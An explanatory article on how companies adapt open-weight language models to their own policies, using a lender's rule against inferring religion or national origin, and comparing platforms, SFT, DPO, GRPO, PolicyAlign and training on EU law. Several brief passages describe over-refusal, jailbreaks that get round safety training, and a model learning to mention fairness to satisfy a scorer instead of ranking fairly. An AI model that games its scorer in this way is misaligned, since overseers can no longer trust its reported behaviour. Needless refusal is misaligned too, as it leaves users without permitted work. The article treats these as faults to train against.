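# Adapting open-weight AI models to changing regulations and ethical standards

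## What does adapting an open-weight model involve?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, and adapting one means changing it to suit a company's needs. The change may teach the model a specialized task, such as reading insurance claims. It may also make the model follow a policy, which is a written set of rules about what the model must, may and must not do. The company bases the policy on the laws it works under and its own ethical standards. Most open-weight models are large language models, which take in text and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot in China, and Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI in the United States, have released models that anyone can download.

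Laws and ethical standards change, but a model's parameters stay the same until someone trains it again.

### Weights and training

A language model generates text through a very long calculation. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them into numbers, and combines these with a large store of other numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters, and they determine how the model responds, according to Constellation Research's *Beyond Public Models*. Open-weight models have from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion weights (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). People don't write these weights by hand and can't find a rule in them by reading through them.

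Pre-training gives the weights their first useful values. The training program shows the model an enormous quantity of general text and scores each guess:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{the token that actually came next})$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question, because a list of further questions is also a plausible continuation. It has also picked up prejudices from the training text, as well as factual knowledge such as chemistry.

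Post-training follows pre-training and shapes how the model responds. It also adjusts the weights to improve a score, but it uses a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data, such as example answers, comparisons between answers, or tasks that a program can mark. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), which advertises a service of this kind, describes it as teaching an existing model a specific job. The two stages can be months apart. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters, NVIDIA (2026) gives September 2025 as the cutoff for pre-training data and May 2026 for post-training data. Developers do post-training first, and companies that download their models then do more on the same weights. Some writers use the term more broadly. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh,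 Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) counts 48 post-training techniques, including some that don't change the weights, such as rewriting a prompt.

Safety training is the part of the developer's post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or handle them with care. This is hard because harmful and harmless requests can look alike. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of a defence analyst who asks a model to summarise public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, and then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. A good model helps with the summary and declines to give the instructions. Declining both is also a fault, called over-refusal. It is easy to produce, because a model that refuses everything will pass a test made only of dangerous requests.

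The results of safety training are stored in the model's weights, mixed in with what it learned about grammar and arithmetic. The download contains no separate safety component that a company could leave untouched while it trains the rest.

### Open-weight and hosted models

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data, training code and methods, as Gillin notes, and their licences differ in what commercial use they allow. For a model to count as open source, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the information and code needed to derive the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against that definition, and none supplied the required information about data. So a company can usually change a model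 as it likes without being able to find out what went into it. Documents other than the licence may also matter. Vercel points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a separate usage policy as well as a permissive software licence.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the owner's servers and customers send requests over the internet. The owner can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, close an account, or correct a fault for every customer on the same day. A file of weights comes with none of these controls. On a closed network, as Scale AI says of its analyst, no provider-side filter stands between the user and the model, so the only safeguards are the model's own behaviour and whatever the company has built around it.

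Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, writes that a company that runs a model itself becomes responsible for infrastructure, cybersecurity, software updates and compliance. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, draws the same conclusion from October 2026 guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA urge companies to verify where a model came from and add their own safety controls.

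Open-weight and closed models differ less when a company rents an open-weight model from a cloud provider that runs it. The provider can see the traffic and apply filters, much as the owner of a closed model can, but the customer may still take the same weights elsewhere.

### A lender, and the actors around it

For example, a lender operating in the European Union and the United States might download an open-weight model and build an assistant for its loan officers. They would use it to summarise applications, point out missing documents and rank applicants by their ability to repay. One rule in the lender's policy might be that the assistant must not infer an applicant's religion or national origin.

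The applicants' files contain surnames, birthplaces and schools, and a bank statement may show a monthly gift to a church or a mosque. Sorting applicants by income is ordinary work, but a loan officer who asks the model which of them were probably born abroad is asking for what Scale AI calls profiling, the scoring or sorting of people by traits that the model guesses. Scale AI considers profiling most serious in hiring, lending and insurance. It can also happen without anyone asking, if a name or a school changes how the model ranks two otherwise identical files. The lender cannot assume that the developer has dealt with the problem. When Scale AI gave 260 profiling requests to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt as released, the model declined 8% of them.

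The rule is harder to write when it must satisfy several legal systems. One country may forbid lenders to record a trait that another requires them to record so that regulators can check for discrimination. The policy then needs a common core and local variations, and new laws or regulatory decisions may require changes to any of them.

Several organisations influence how the assistant behaves. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) gives the fullest account of their roles. The nonprofit later extended it beyond developers to include model hubs, adapters, application builders and others. Four of these roles matter most here.

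| Actor | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training data, methods and test results, but not what happens on a downloaded copy | The next release, the licence and the documentation, but not copies that others already hold |
| Post-training platform | The customer's examples and the adapted weights, if training runs on the platform's servers | Which models and methods it offers, its terms, and its checks on the jobs it runs |
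| Adapting company (the lender) | The weights, its own data, every request and every answer, but seldom the developer's training data | The weights, the instructions at run time and the checks around the model |
| End user (the loan officer) | The answers on the screen | The wording of a request |

If the platform is a software kit that runs on the lender's own machines, its provider sees nothing. The applicant is not in the table and may never learn that an assistant read the file.

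The developer therefore knows the most about how the model was made but has the least power over it after release. Partnership on AI asks developers to write guidance for those who build on their models, but acknowledges that limited control over open models makes it difficult to ensure that anyone follows it. A licence that forbids harmful uses offers limited help, because usually only the rights holder can enforce it and copies circulate without the holder's knowledge. Partnership on AI makes adapters and application developers responsible for measures that fit a particular use, such as content filters for one application. The lender is therefore responsible for implementing the rule about religion and national origin.

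### Three places for a rule

The lender can put its rule in the weights by training the model on examples of profiling requests and similar lawful requests until it declines the former and carries out the latter. Every copy of the model, in every branch office, then has this behaviour, and no loan officer can remove it by rewording a request. But the behaviour is a tendency rather than a written clause that someone could look up. To change it, the lender has to train the model again and test the new version.

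The lender can also put the rule in the instructions the model receives at run time. Its software adds text before each request that tells the model what its job is and what it must not do. Because the model processes this text with every request, the compliance department can edit it and have the change in force within hours. The lender can also use different text for France and Texas. Whether this works depends on how reliably the model follows instructions, which is a result of its training.

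The lender can instead leave the model unchanged and build a separate check around it. A filter screens requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the loan officer, and blocks any that break the rule. The filter may be a list of forbidden phrases, a human reviewer, or a guard model, a second and usually smaller model trained to compare text with a policy. NVIDIA's guard model, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, lets customers supply their own safety policy. This kind of check changes what gets through without changing what the main model would have written.

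Afdideh and colleagues draw similar boundaries. Their survey separates techniques that update a model's parameters from techniques that add to its context. It leaves out guardrails, moderation filters and human review because these do not modify the model, though Afdideh and colleagues note that a regulator may still care about them. A company can use the parameters, the context and these outside safeguards all at once, and the same sentence of policy can appear in each.

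### Why companies choose this route

The owner of a hosted model would otherwise do all this work, so companies need a reason to take it on. Shrivastava reports that in Mozilla's developer survey, 30% of those who chose open models gave lower cost as their main reason and 28% gave privacy.

Privacy is probably a lender's first concern, because its files consist of payslips and bank statements. Falconer (2026) argues in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that companies want control over where data goes, how the model behaves and how exposed they are to a vendor, and that in healthcare, law and finance sending data to an outside service is often not an option. Falconer works for a software vendor, Confluent, but other sources offer some support. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relayed a report that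 large firms were limiting their use of advanced models because they worried about customers' intellectual property. ITPro's *The pros and cons of open source AI for business* reports Nvidia's finding that financial firms deploy open-weight models at higher rates than most, though Nvidia releases such models and sells the chips they run on.

The cost argument for open-weight models depends on heavy use. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the dating company Tinder expected in January 2026 to spend about $1 million on AI that year, but by July was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It has begun to send some of its users' requests to open-weight models. The telecoms company AT&T, which processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and aims for 70% within a year. But a company that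 only wants to lower its costs may not need open weights, because hosted proprietary models can also be inexpensive. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) describes coding tests by the data company Databricks in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, another proprietary model, at about a thirtieth of the cost per task.

Independence from a vendor became a more concrete concern in June 2026, when a US export-control order made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for about 20 days. Customers had no say and, as Shrivastava notes, no recourse. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection, reports that three companies handle roughly 88% of the production traffic that US enterprises send to AI services. A company can keep running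 a model it has downloaded whatever the developer decides, but governments can still restrict its use. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an executive interviewed in Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* warned that Western users could lose the right to use them. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

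It is hard to say how many companies have acted on these reasons. On the Databricks gateway, a service through which companies send requests to many different models, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November. According to Le Monde Informatique, it had reached about 33% in September, then levelled off while OpenAI was cutting prices. The share covers only models that Databricks itself hosts. On a similar service, Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) put the open-weight share at 29% of tokens but less than 4% of spending in June, and Gillin cites 56% of tokens for August. These figures cover only customers of two gateways, and a few heavy users can greatly change a token count.

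Surveys and interviews suggest more modest use. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models are far from the norm in large companies, though they are more popular in highly regulated industries. Mozilla reports that 79% of developers use open models but only 51% have put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. These figures include models that companies run as released, so the number of companies that have trained a model to their own policy must be smaller, and may be much smaller.

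## How does a post-training platform turn a written policy into behaviour?

A post-training platform trains an existing model on whatever its customer supplies: example answers, comparisons between answers, or a way of scoring them. Someone first has to convert a written policy into one of these forms. The lender's rule forbids its assistant from inferring an applicant's religion or national origin. It leaves open whether the assistant should decline a whole request when only half of it asks for a guess, and whether it may repeat a birthplace that the applicant wrote on the form. The writer of each training example settles such a question, even if they never notice it.

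### One job from start to finish

NVIDIA's *About Fine-Tuning* outlines the process for NeMo Customizer, the company's software for training existing models. The customer specifies a base model, formats a dataset, starts a training job and monitors it until it finishes. The job produces either an adapter attached to the base model or a complete new set of weights. The customer then deploys the result before evaluating it, because a model has to be running to be tested. At this stage, deployment can mean running the model on a test server that no loan officer uses.

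The choice of base model depends partly on the platform. NeMo Customizer's catalogue lists Llama, Nemotron, Phi and gpt-oss models, while *Tinker*, a training service from the American AI company Thinking Machines, accepts open-weight models from 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters. Published comparisons are of limited help to a lender. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led on most of the public tests. Those tests cover coding, science and office work, so a lender would still have to test the candidates on its own requests. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes companies doing this. The coding-software company Cursor, for example, picked Kimi K2.5 after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on its own code.

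Some platforms also let the customer choose how much training the base model has already had. *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of its Nova models from pre-training, mid-training and post-training. AWS says an early checkpoint learns new subjects most readily. But a customer who starts there also has to carry out or buy the later stages, including safety training. A fully trained model is a more natural start for a lender that wants to change how an assistant behaves and doesn't need to teach it a new subject.

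During data preparation, the lender turns the policy into training examples. Models can memorise sensitive text from their training data, so it is safer to base the examples on invented applicants than on the lender's real files. NVIDIA's NeMo suite includes tools for removing personal information from documents and for generating synthetic datasets. The lender also needs examples of ordinary work, because training on new material alone can damage abilities the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, AWS lets Nova customers mix their own data with data that Amazon has selected.

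The training run changes either all the weights or only an adapter. A low-rank adapter leaves each large table of weights $W$ as it was and adds the product of two narrow tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training adjusts only the numbers in $B$ and $A$. Training an adapter takes fewer processors than full training, and a company can store many adapters beside one base model. A lender could have one for France and another for Texas. Thinking Machines offers only adapters and believes they perform as well as full training for many important uses, especially in reinforcement learning.

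Evaluation usually means comparing several trained versions. The lender needs to test each one on profiling requests that did not appear in training, on lawful requests that resemble them, and on general tasks to check whether training damaged its other abilities. Together AI, a cloud company, lets customers load several adapters onto one server and compare them on the same traffic. Its production workflow then merges the best adapter into the base model and quantises the result, storing each weight with less precision so that the model costs less to run. Quantising changes the weights after the comparison, so the lender should repeat its tests on the quantised model.

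### Who controls the training and who keeps the weights

A managed service requires the least work from the customer, who uploads data, picks settings and waits. With Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, the customer writes the training program. Together AI also sells a managed service, called Fine-Tuning.

With Together Post-Training or Tinker, the customer writes the training loop, a short Python program, and the provider runs its computationally heavy steps on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. In each round of reinforcement learning on Together, the model generates answers, the customer's code scores them, and the service calculates how each weight should change. The service then updates the weights and copies them to the machines that will generate the next answers. The scoring code is entirely the customer's, so the lender can express its rule as precisely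 as it likes, but the service won't detect if the code rewards the wrong thing.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge*, which the French developer launched in March 2026, covers more stages of a model's development. Customers can pre-train a model on their internal documents, post-train it for particular tasks, and use reinforcement learning to align it with internal policies. They can also test it against compliance rules before release. VentureBeat reports that the methods include supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Mistral gives the example of banks that train models on compliance frameworks, risk procedures and regulatory documents. This is useful, but a model trained on a rulebook doesn't necessarily learn to follow it. Pre-training scores the model on how well it predicts the next word of the rulebook, not on what it would do when a loan officer asks it to break a rule.

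AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* covers a similar range for Nova models, whose weights Amazon does not publish. Customers can run their scoring code in their own environment, which helps if the score depends on internal systems. The product also includes a toolkit that aligns models with Amazon's responsible AI guidelines during training, so a lender's model may follow Amazon's standards as well as the lender's. NVIDIA's NeMo is a set of open libraries for preparing data, training, testing and adding guardrails. A company can run them on its own premises, but then it has to supply the engineers.

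These products differ most in whether customers can take their trained models elsewhere. Together AI and Thinking Machines let customers download the trained weights and run them elsewhere. Mistral AI advertises deployment on the customer's own machines, in a public or private cloud, or on a device. AWS promises that every model a customer builds "stays yours", but according to its *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model*, which covers the first generation of Nova models, a customised model must be stored in a bucket that Amazon manages. The customer therefore has exclusive use of the model, but only inside AWS. A customer who adapts an open-weight model on AWS is in a stronger position, because the base model is also available outside AWS.

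| Product | What the customer supplies | What the provider runs | Where the trained model can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together Post-Training | Data, scoring code and training loop | Generation, weight updates and GPUs | On Together, or anywhere after download |
| Tinker | Data, loss function and training loop | Training of adapters on its GPUs | Anywhere after download |
| Mistral Forge | Internal documents, policies and tests | Training pipelines and tested recipes | Own premises or a choice of clouds |
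| Amazon Nova Forge | Data and scoring code | Checkpoints, extra data, recipes and GPUs | On AWS |
| NVIDIA NeMo | Data, settings and staff | Nothing, if the customer hosts it | Wherever the customer runs it |

A lender has good reason to prefer a product that lets it download the model file if it expects regulators to ask for an old version or may want to change supplier. Even then, the platform's terms of use may restrict what the lender can do with the model.

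### One rule in three training methods

Most of these platforms offer some combination of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, each of which needs different data. The table shows what the lender might write for a request that breaks its rule and for a lawful request about the same files.

| Method | "Which of these applicants were probably born abroad?" | "Which of these applicants have not sent proof of address?" |
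|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | An answer that declines to guess and offers a ranking by income and debts | The correct list of names |
| Direct preference optimisation | Preferred: the same polite refusal. Rejected: a list of guesses | Preferred: the correct list. Rejected: a refusal that mentions national origin |
| Reinforcement learning | One point for giving no hint about birthplace, one for offering a lawful alternative | One point for naming the right applicants, one for adding no needless warning |

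The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because it guards against over-refusal.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce example answers. Red Hat (2025) calls it the most fundamental post-training method. For a request $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token. This is the pre-training loss again, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer. The method is cheap and easy to inspect, since a compliance officer can read every example. Its weakness is that the model only ever practises continuing someone else's perfect answer. In use it has to continue its own text, including any bad start it has made.

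**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers to the same request. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, of the model as it was at the start. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

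The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the first logarithm to 5 and lowers the second to −5. The bracket is then 10, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. DPO suits rules that people find easier to recognise than to write out. For example, a lender's staff may disagree about the ideal refusal but quickly agree which of two answers is worse.

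**Reinforcement learning** needs no example answers. The model writes several of its own, and a program, a person or another model scores each against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must do. A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each answer against the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

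$R_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is the group-relative advantage. If five answers to the question about birthplaces score 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 on the lender's two-point rubric, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.89. Training then makes the tokens of the two best answers, which have an advantage of 1.12, more likely and those of the two worst, which have −1.12, less likely. GRPO limits how far one round can move the probabilities and penalises drift from a reference model.

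If all five answers break the rule, they all score zero. Each score then equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore often begin with some supervised fine-tuning, so that at least a few answers follow the rule. A course by Argonne National Laboratory (2026) lists this sequence among the recipes for open models.

An advantage of reinforcement learning for the lender is that it can target silent profiling, which can't be detected from a single answer. A scoring program could submit the same file twice under different surnames and give a point only if the rank stays the same. But the method rewards whatever the scorer measures. If the scorer is a model that gives points for any mention of fairness, the assistant will learn to mention fairness whether or not it ranks files fairly.

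### PolicyAlign

With all three methods, someone must write the answers, label the pairs or design the rubric. In *PolicyAlign* (June 2026), Wu, Fang and colleagues, most of whom work on applications of Alibaba's Qwen models, try to train from the policy document alone. They argue that policies often appear before anyone has collected examples for them. Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. It spread so fast in early 2026 that Chinese agencies issued urgent safety guidance in March, while good training data for the new rules remained scarce.

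One definition of success sets two conditions. On harmful requests, the probability that the model gives an answer the policy permits must be at least $1-\epsilon$. On harmless requests, the probability that its answer is both permitted and helpful must be at least $1-\delta$, which limits over-refusal. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small tolerances for error.

A model often behaves better with the policy in its prompt, and this method trains it to behave that way without the policy there. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the policy with each request, while another copy, the student, receives only the request. Training makes the student answer as the teacher would.

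A strong model, such as GPT-5.4, receives the policy and writes many requests that would violate it, varying the type of violation, its severity and the wording. For the lender, the model might write one request that openly asks for a list of foreign-born applicants and another that presents the same task as market research on surnames. No person writes or labels anything at this step.

**Choosing the useful ones.** Some of these requests are badly written, and others teach nothing because the student already handles them well. Wu and colleagues therefore have both copies answer each request and calculate a policy-sensitivity score:

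$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_T \mid x)$$

Here $y_S$ is the student's answer, $y_T$ is the teacher's, and $\bar{\ell}_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to an answer. Suppose the student lists the foreign-born applicants, with an average of −0.4, and gives the teacher's refusal an average of −2.1. The score is 1.7, which is high because the student gives the refusal a much lower probability than its own answer. The policy would therefore change the student's behaviour a great deal here. If the student would have refused anyway, the two averages are close and the score is near zero. Training uses only the requests with the highest scores. The score does not measure whether the teacher's answer is right, so a confused answer could also score highly if the student gives it a low probability.

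**Training the student.** The student writes a full answer to each chosen request. At every token of that answer, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token, and minimises the difference:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x, C)\big)\right]$$

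$C$ is the policy, $\hat{y}$ is the student's own answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the teacher. Because the student trains on text it wrote itself, it also learns what to do after a bad start, which supervised fine-tuning does not teach.

$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \ln(p/q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Its value depends on the order of $p$ and $q$, and Wu and colleagues put the student first, which is the reverse form. Suppose that at the first word of an answer the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01. That word alone adds $0.6 \times \ln 60$, or about 2.5, to the loss. If the teacher often opens with "Unfortunately" and the student almost never does, that word adds almost nothing. The reverse form therefore suits a prohibition, because it heavily penalises the student for producing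 what the teacher would avoid, without requiring the student to copy every phrase the teacher might use.

The teacher also changes during training. After each step, its weights become a mixture of 99% of their old values and 1% of the student's. The main runs were short, at 50 steps with 128 answers each.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The violations column gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, averaged over four public tests. The next column gives the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests that it answered fully, so a low figure means the model refuses too many of them. General ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

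| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Violations (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| GRPO with a policy-based reward | 7.5 | 82.0 | 43.6 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

All the trained versions broke the policy far less often than the model with the policy in its prompt, but they differed by only about a point, which is too little to choose between them. PolicyAlign's main advantage is that it preserved the model's mathematical ability. Supervised fine-tuning cut the model's mathematics score from 53.4% to 40.4%, while PolicyAlign raised it slightly. PolicyAlign still caused some over-refusal, since it fully answered 88.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 94.4% for the original model.

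The average of 31.5% also combines very different results. The original model gave unsafe answers to at most 2.2% of plainly harmful requests, but to more than 60% of those in the two tests of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training. PolicyAlign reduced the jailbreak figures to 12.4% and 15.4%, so nearly all the improvement is in resistance to jailbreaks. These four tests provide little evidence about how it would work for a lender whose loan officers ask forbidden questions openly and whose model starts out answering most of them.

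The tests in specialised fields come closer to the lender's case. Wu and colleagues gave the same model policies for law, finance and medicine, and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. On one test, PolicyAlign lowered the average from 3.94 to 2.08 in law and from 4.29 to 2.21 in finance. On a second finance test the average fell from 1.93 to 1.13, and on a medical test from 1.75 to 1.10. After PolicyAlign, the finance model still answered 99.3% of harmless requests, and its score on financial questions stayed at 42%. After supervised fine-tuning, those figures were 85.6% and 35%. In medicine, exam scores fell by about 1.5 points with PolicyAlign and by 13 with supervised fine-tuning. The finance model is much better than before, but an average harmfulness above 2 still leaves room for many bad answers, so a lender could not leave it unsupervised.

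The filter seems to be essential to PolicyAlign. On one jailbreak test, 12.4% of responses were unsafe when Wu and colleagues used the filter to choose the training requests, compared with 25.9% when they chose them at random. The figure for supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method, was 13.7%, so PolicyAlign did better on this test only with the filter.

The figures are likely to differ on a current model, because the three models in the study date from 2024 and have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, while companies now adapt models many times larger. Size made a difference even within the study. With the policy in the prompt, the violation rate was 19.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 7.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. PolicyAlign reduced the larger model's rate to 3.0%, but that model had less room to improve. A model that follows written instructions very reliably might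 gain little from having the policy trained in, though the study did not test this.

The study's tests were also limited to single requests, whereas a loan officer may work towards a forbidden question over ten messages. Wu and colleagues assume a clear policy, but acknowledge that real ones may be long, ambiguous or partly overlapping. PolicyAlign can resolve an ambiguity only by adopting the teacher's reading. If the lender's rule doesn't say whether the assistant may repeat a birthplace from the form, the teacher's output will determine the answer without anyone at the lender approving it. Writing examples by hand is slower, but it requires someone to decide what the rule means in such cases.

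### Training on the text of the law

A lender might want to train a model directly on the laws its policy is based on. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safety Compliance* with the EU AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They trained a model to read a description of an AI system's conduct, reason about the relevant provisions and decide whether the law permits or prohibits that conduct.

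Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR comes with thousands of worked cases, so Hu and colleagues generated them. They arranged each law as a tree, with general provisions at the top and individual clauses at the ends of the branches. They then joined the text along each path from top to bottom, so that each clause came with its context. For each path, they used DeepSeek-V3.1 to write one permitted and one prohibited case, including parties, facts and arguments. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, half for training and half for testing.

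The training followed the sequence described above. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate DeepSeek's written reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. GRPO then improved it, with five answers to each case and a score that a simple program could calculate:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(R_{\text{comply}} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right)$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 if not, and $R_{\text{comply}}$ is 1 if the verdict is correct. An answer in the required layout scores 1.11 if its verdict is correct and 0.11 if it is wrong. The program never checks the reasoning, so a correct verdict with a bad legal argument can still score 1.11.

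| Share of correct verdicts (%) | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as released | 56.4 | 65.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 63.7 | 75.7 |
| After GRPO as well | 66.9 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 48.3 | 48.2 |

The training clearly helped, and most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning. But the final model still misjudged a third of the cases under the AI Act, where random guessing would misjudge half, so it can't decide what a lender may lawfully do. On the chapter about prohibited practices, it was right only 54% of the time.

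The row for DeepSeek-V3.1 gives reason to doubt the test itself. DeepSeek wrote the cases and their verdicts, but when it judged the cases afresh, its new verdicts matched the originals only about six times in ten. Some of the original verdicts are probably wrong or depend on details that the cases leave out, even though three doctoral students rated a sample of 100 cases very highly for coherence, relevance and fit with the law. If so, the trained model partly learned how DeepSeek writes a "prohibited" case, and it could be less accurate on real disputes.

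The trained model classifies conduct, but this doesn't make an assistant behave lawfully. The lender could use it to score answers during reinforcement learning or as a check around the assistant, but its errors would carry over in both roles. Statutes are also a poor substitute for a policy, because a law leaves a company many choices about how to comply and the policy records which ones it has made.

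### The cost of a large project

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, has done much more training than a single rule would require. It began with commercial models and simple adapters. Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, told Lorica that these improved the tasks the company trained for, but other abilities got worse. The company then moved to retraining an open-weight model in full. Its model, Thomson, powers part of its legal assistant, CoCounsel.

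According to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, Thomson Reuters wrote a constitution, a document that sets out its style and values, including journalistic objectivity, and used DPO to align Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B with it. The constitution is public, so other companies can adapt it. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that the realigned model is called Snowdon and is the base for another model, Thomson. To build Thomson, the company trained Snowdon on about 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text, selected from a pool of 19 trillion, followed by several stages of post-training.

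The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, about 1% of the total. Lorica and SiliconANGLE both report that the whole effort cost roughly $40 million over two years, including staff and all the earlier computing. Thomson Reuters says the team had no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, with at most 368 NVIDIA B200 processors available at any time. The team could also call on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and on tests that showed when the model improved in law but got worse at something else.

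A lender that only wants to change how a model behaves has a far smaller job. PolicyAlign's main runs used 6,400 of the model's own answers and no new knowledge of banking. But platform prices cover only the part of the work that was cheapest in the Thomson Reuters figures. They leave out the people who interpret the policy, write the examples and judge the results. The work also continues after the first run, because better base models keep appearing. Thomson Reuters (2026) says it has changed the model underneath Thomson many times and will continue to do so.

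C3 AI, a business-software company, shows that a smaller team can keep this up. Its software describes data with a proprietary system that public training text doesn't cover. When Lorica looked at its results, general models that could look up the documentation passed only 11% of the company's internal coding tests. With agents and tools, the best models passed about 60%, but each answer took around two minutes. C3 AI has trained its own models on five generations of open-weight bases with what it describes as a small data-science group, but it already had the code, documentation, user feedback and tests that a new company would have to create.

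Both companies use their own models for only some tasks. C3 AI uses its model for coding, documentation and customer support for its own products, and the rest of its platform works with other companies' models. Thomson does between 5% and 10% of the AI processing in CoCounsel, mainly reviewing large collections of contracts, and CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well.

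## Which rules belong in the weights, and which outside them?

Suppose the lender works in France, New York and Texas, and each changes a rule that affects the assistant four times a year. If the lender has trained each jurisdiction's rules into a separate adapter, it has to write new examples, train and test twelve times a year. If it instead keeps the rules in a text that a guard model receives with every request, it edits the text twelve times and doesn't change the weights.

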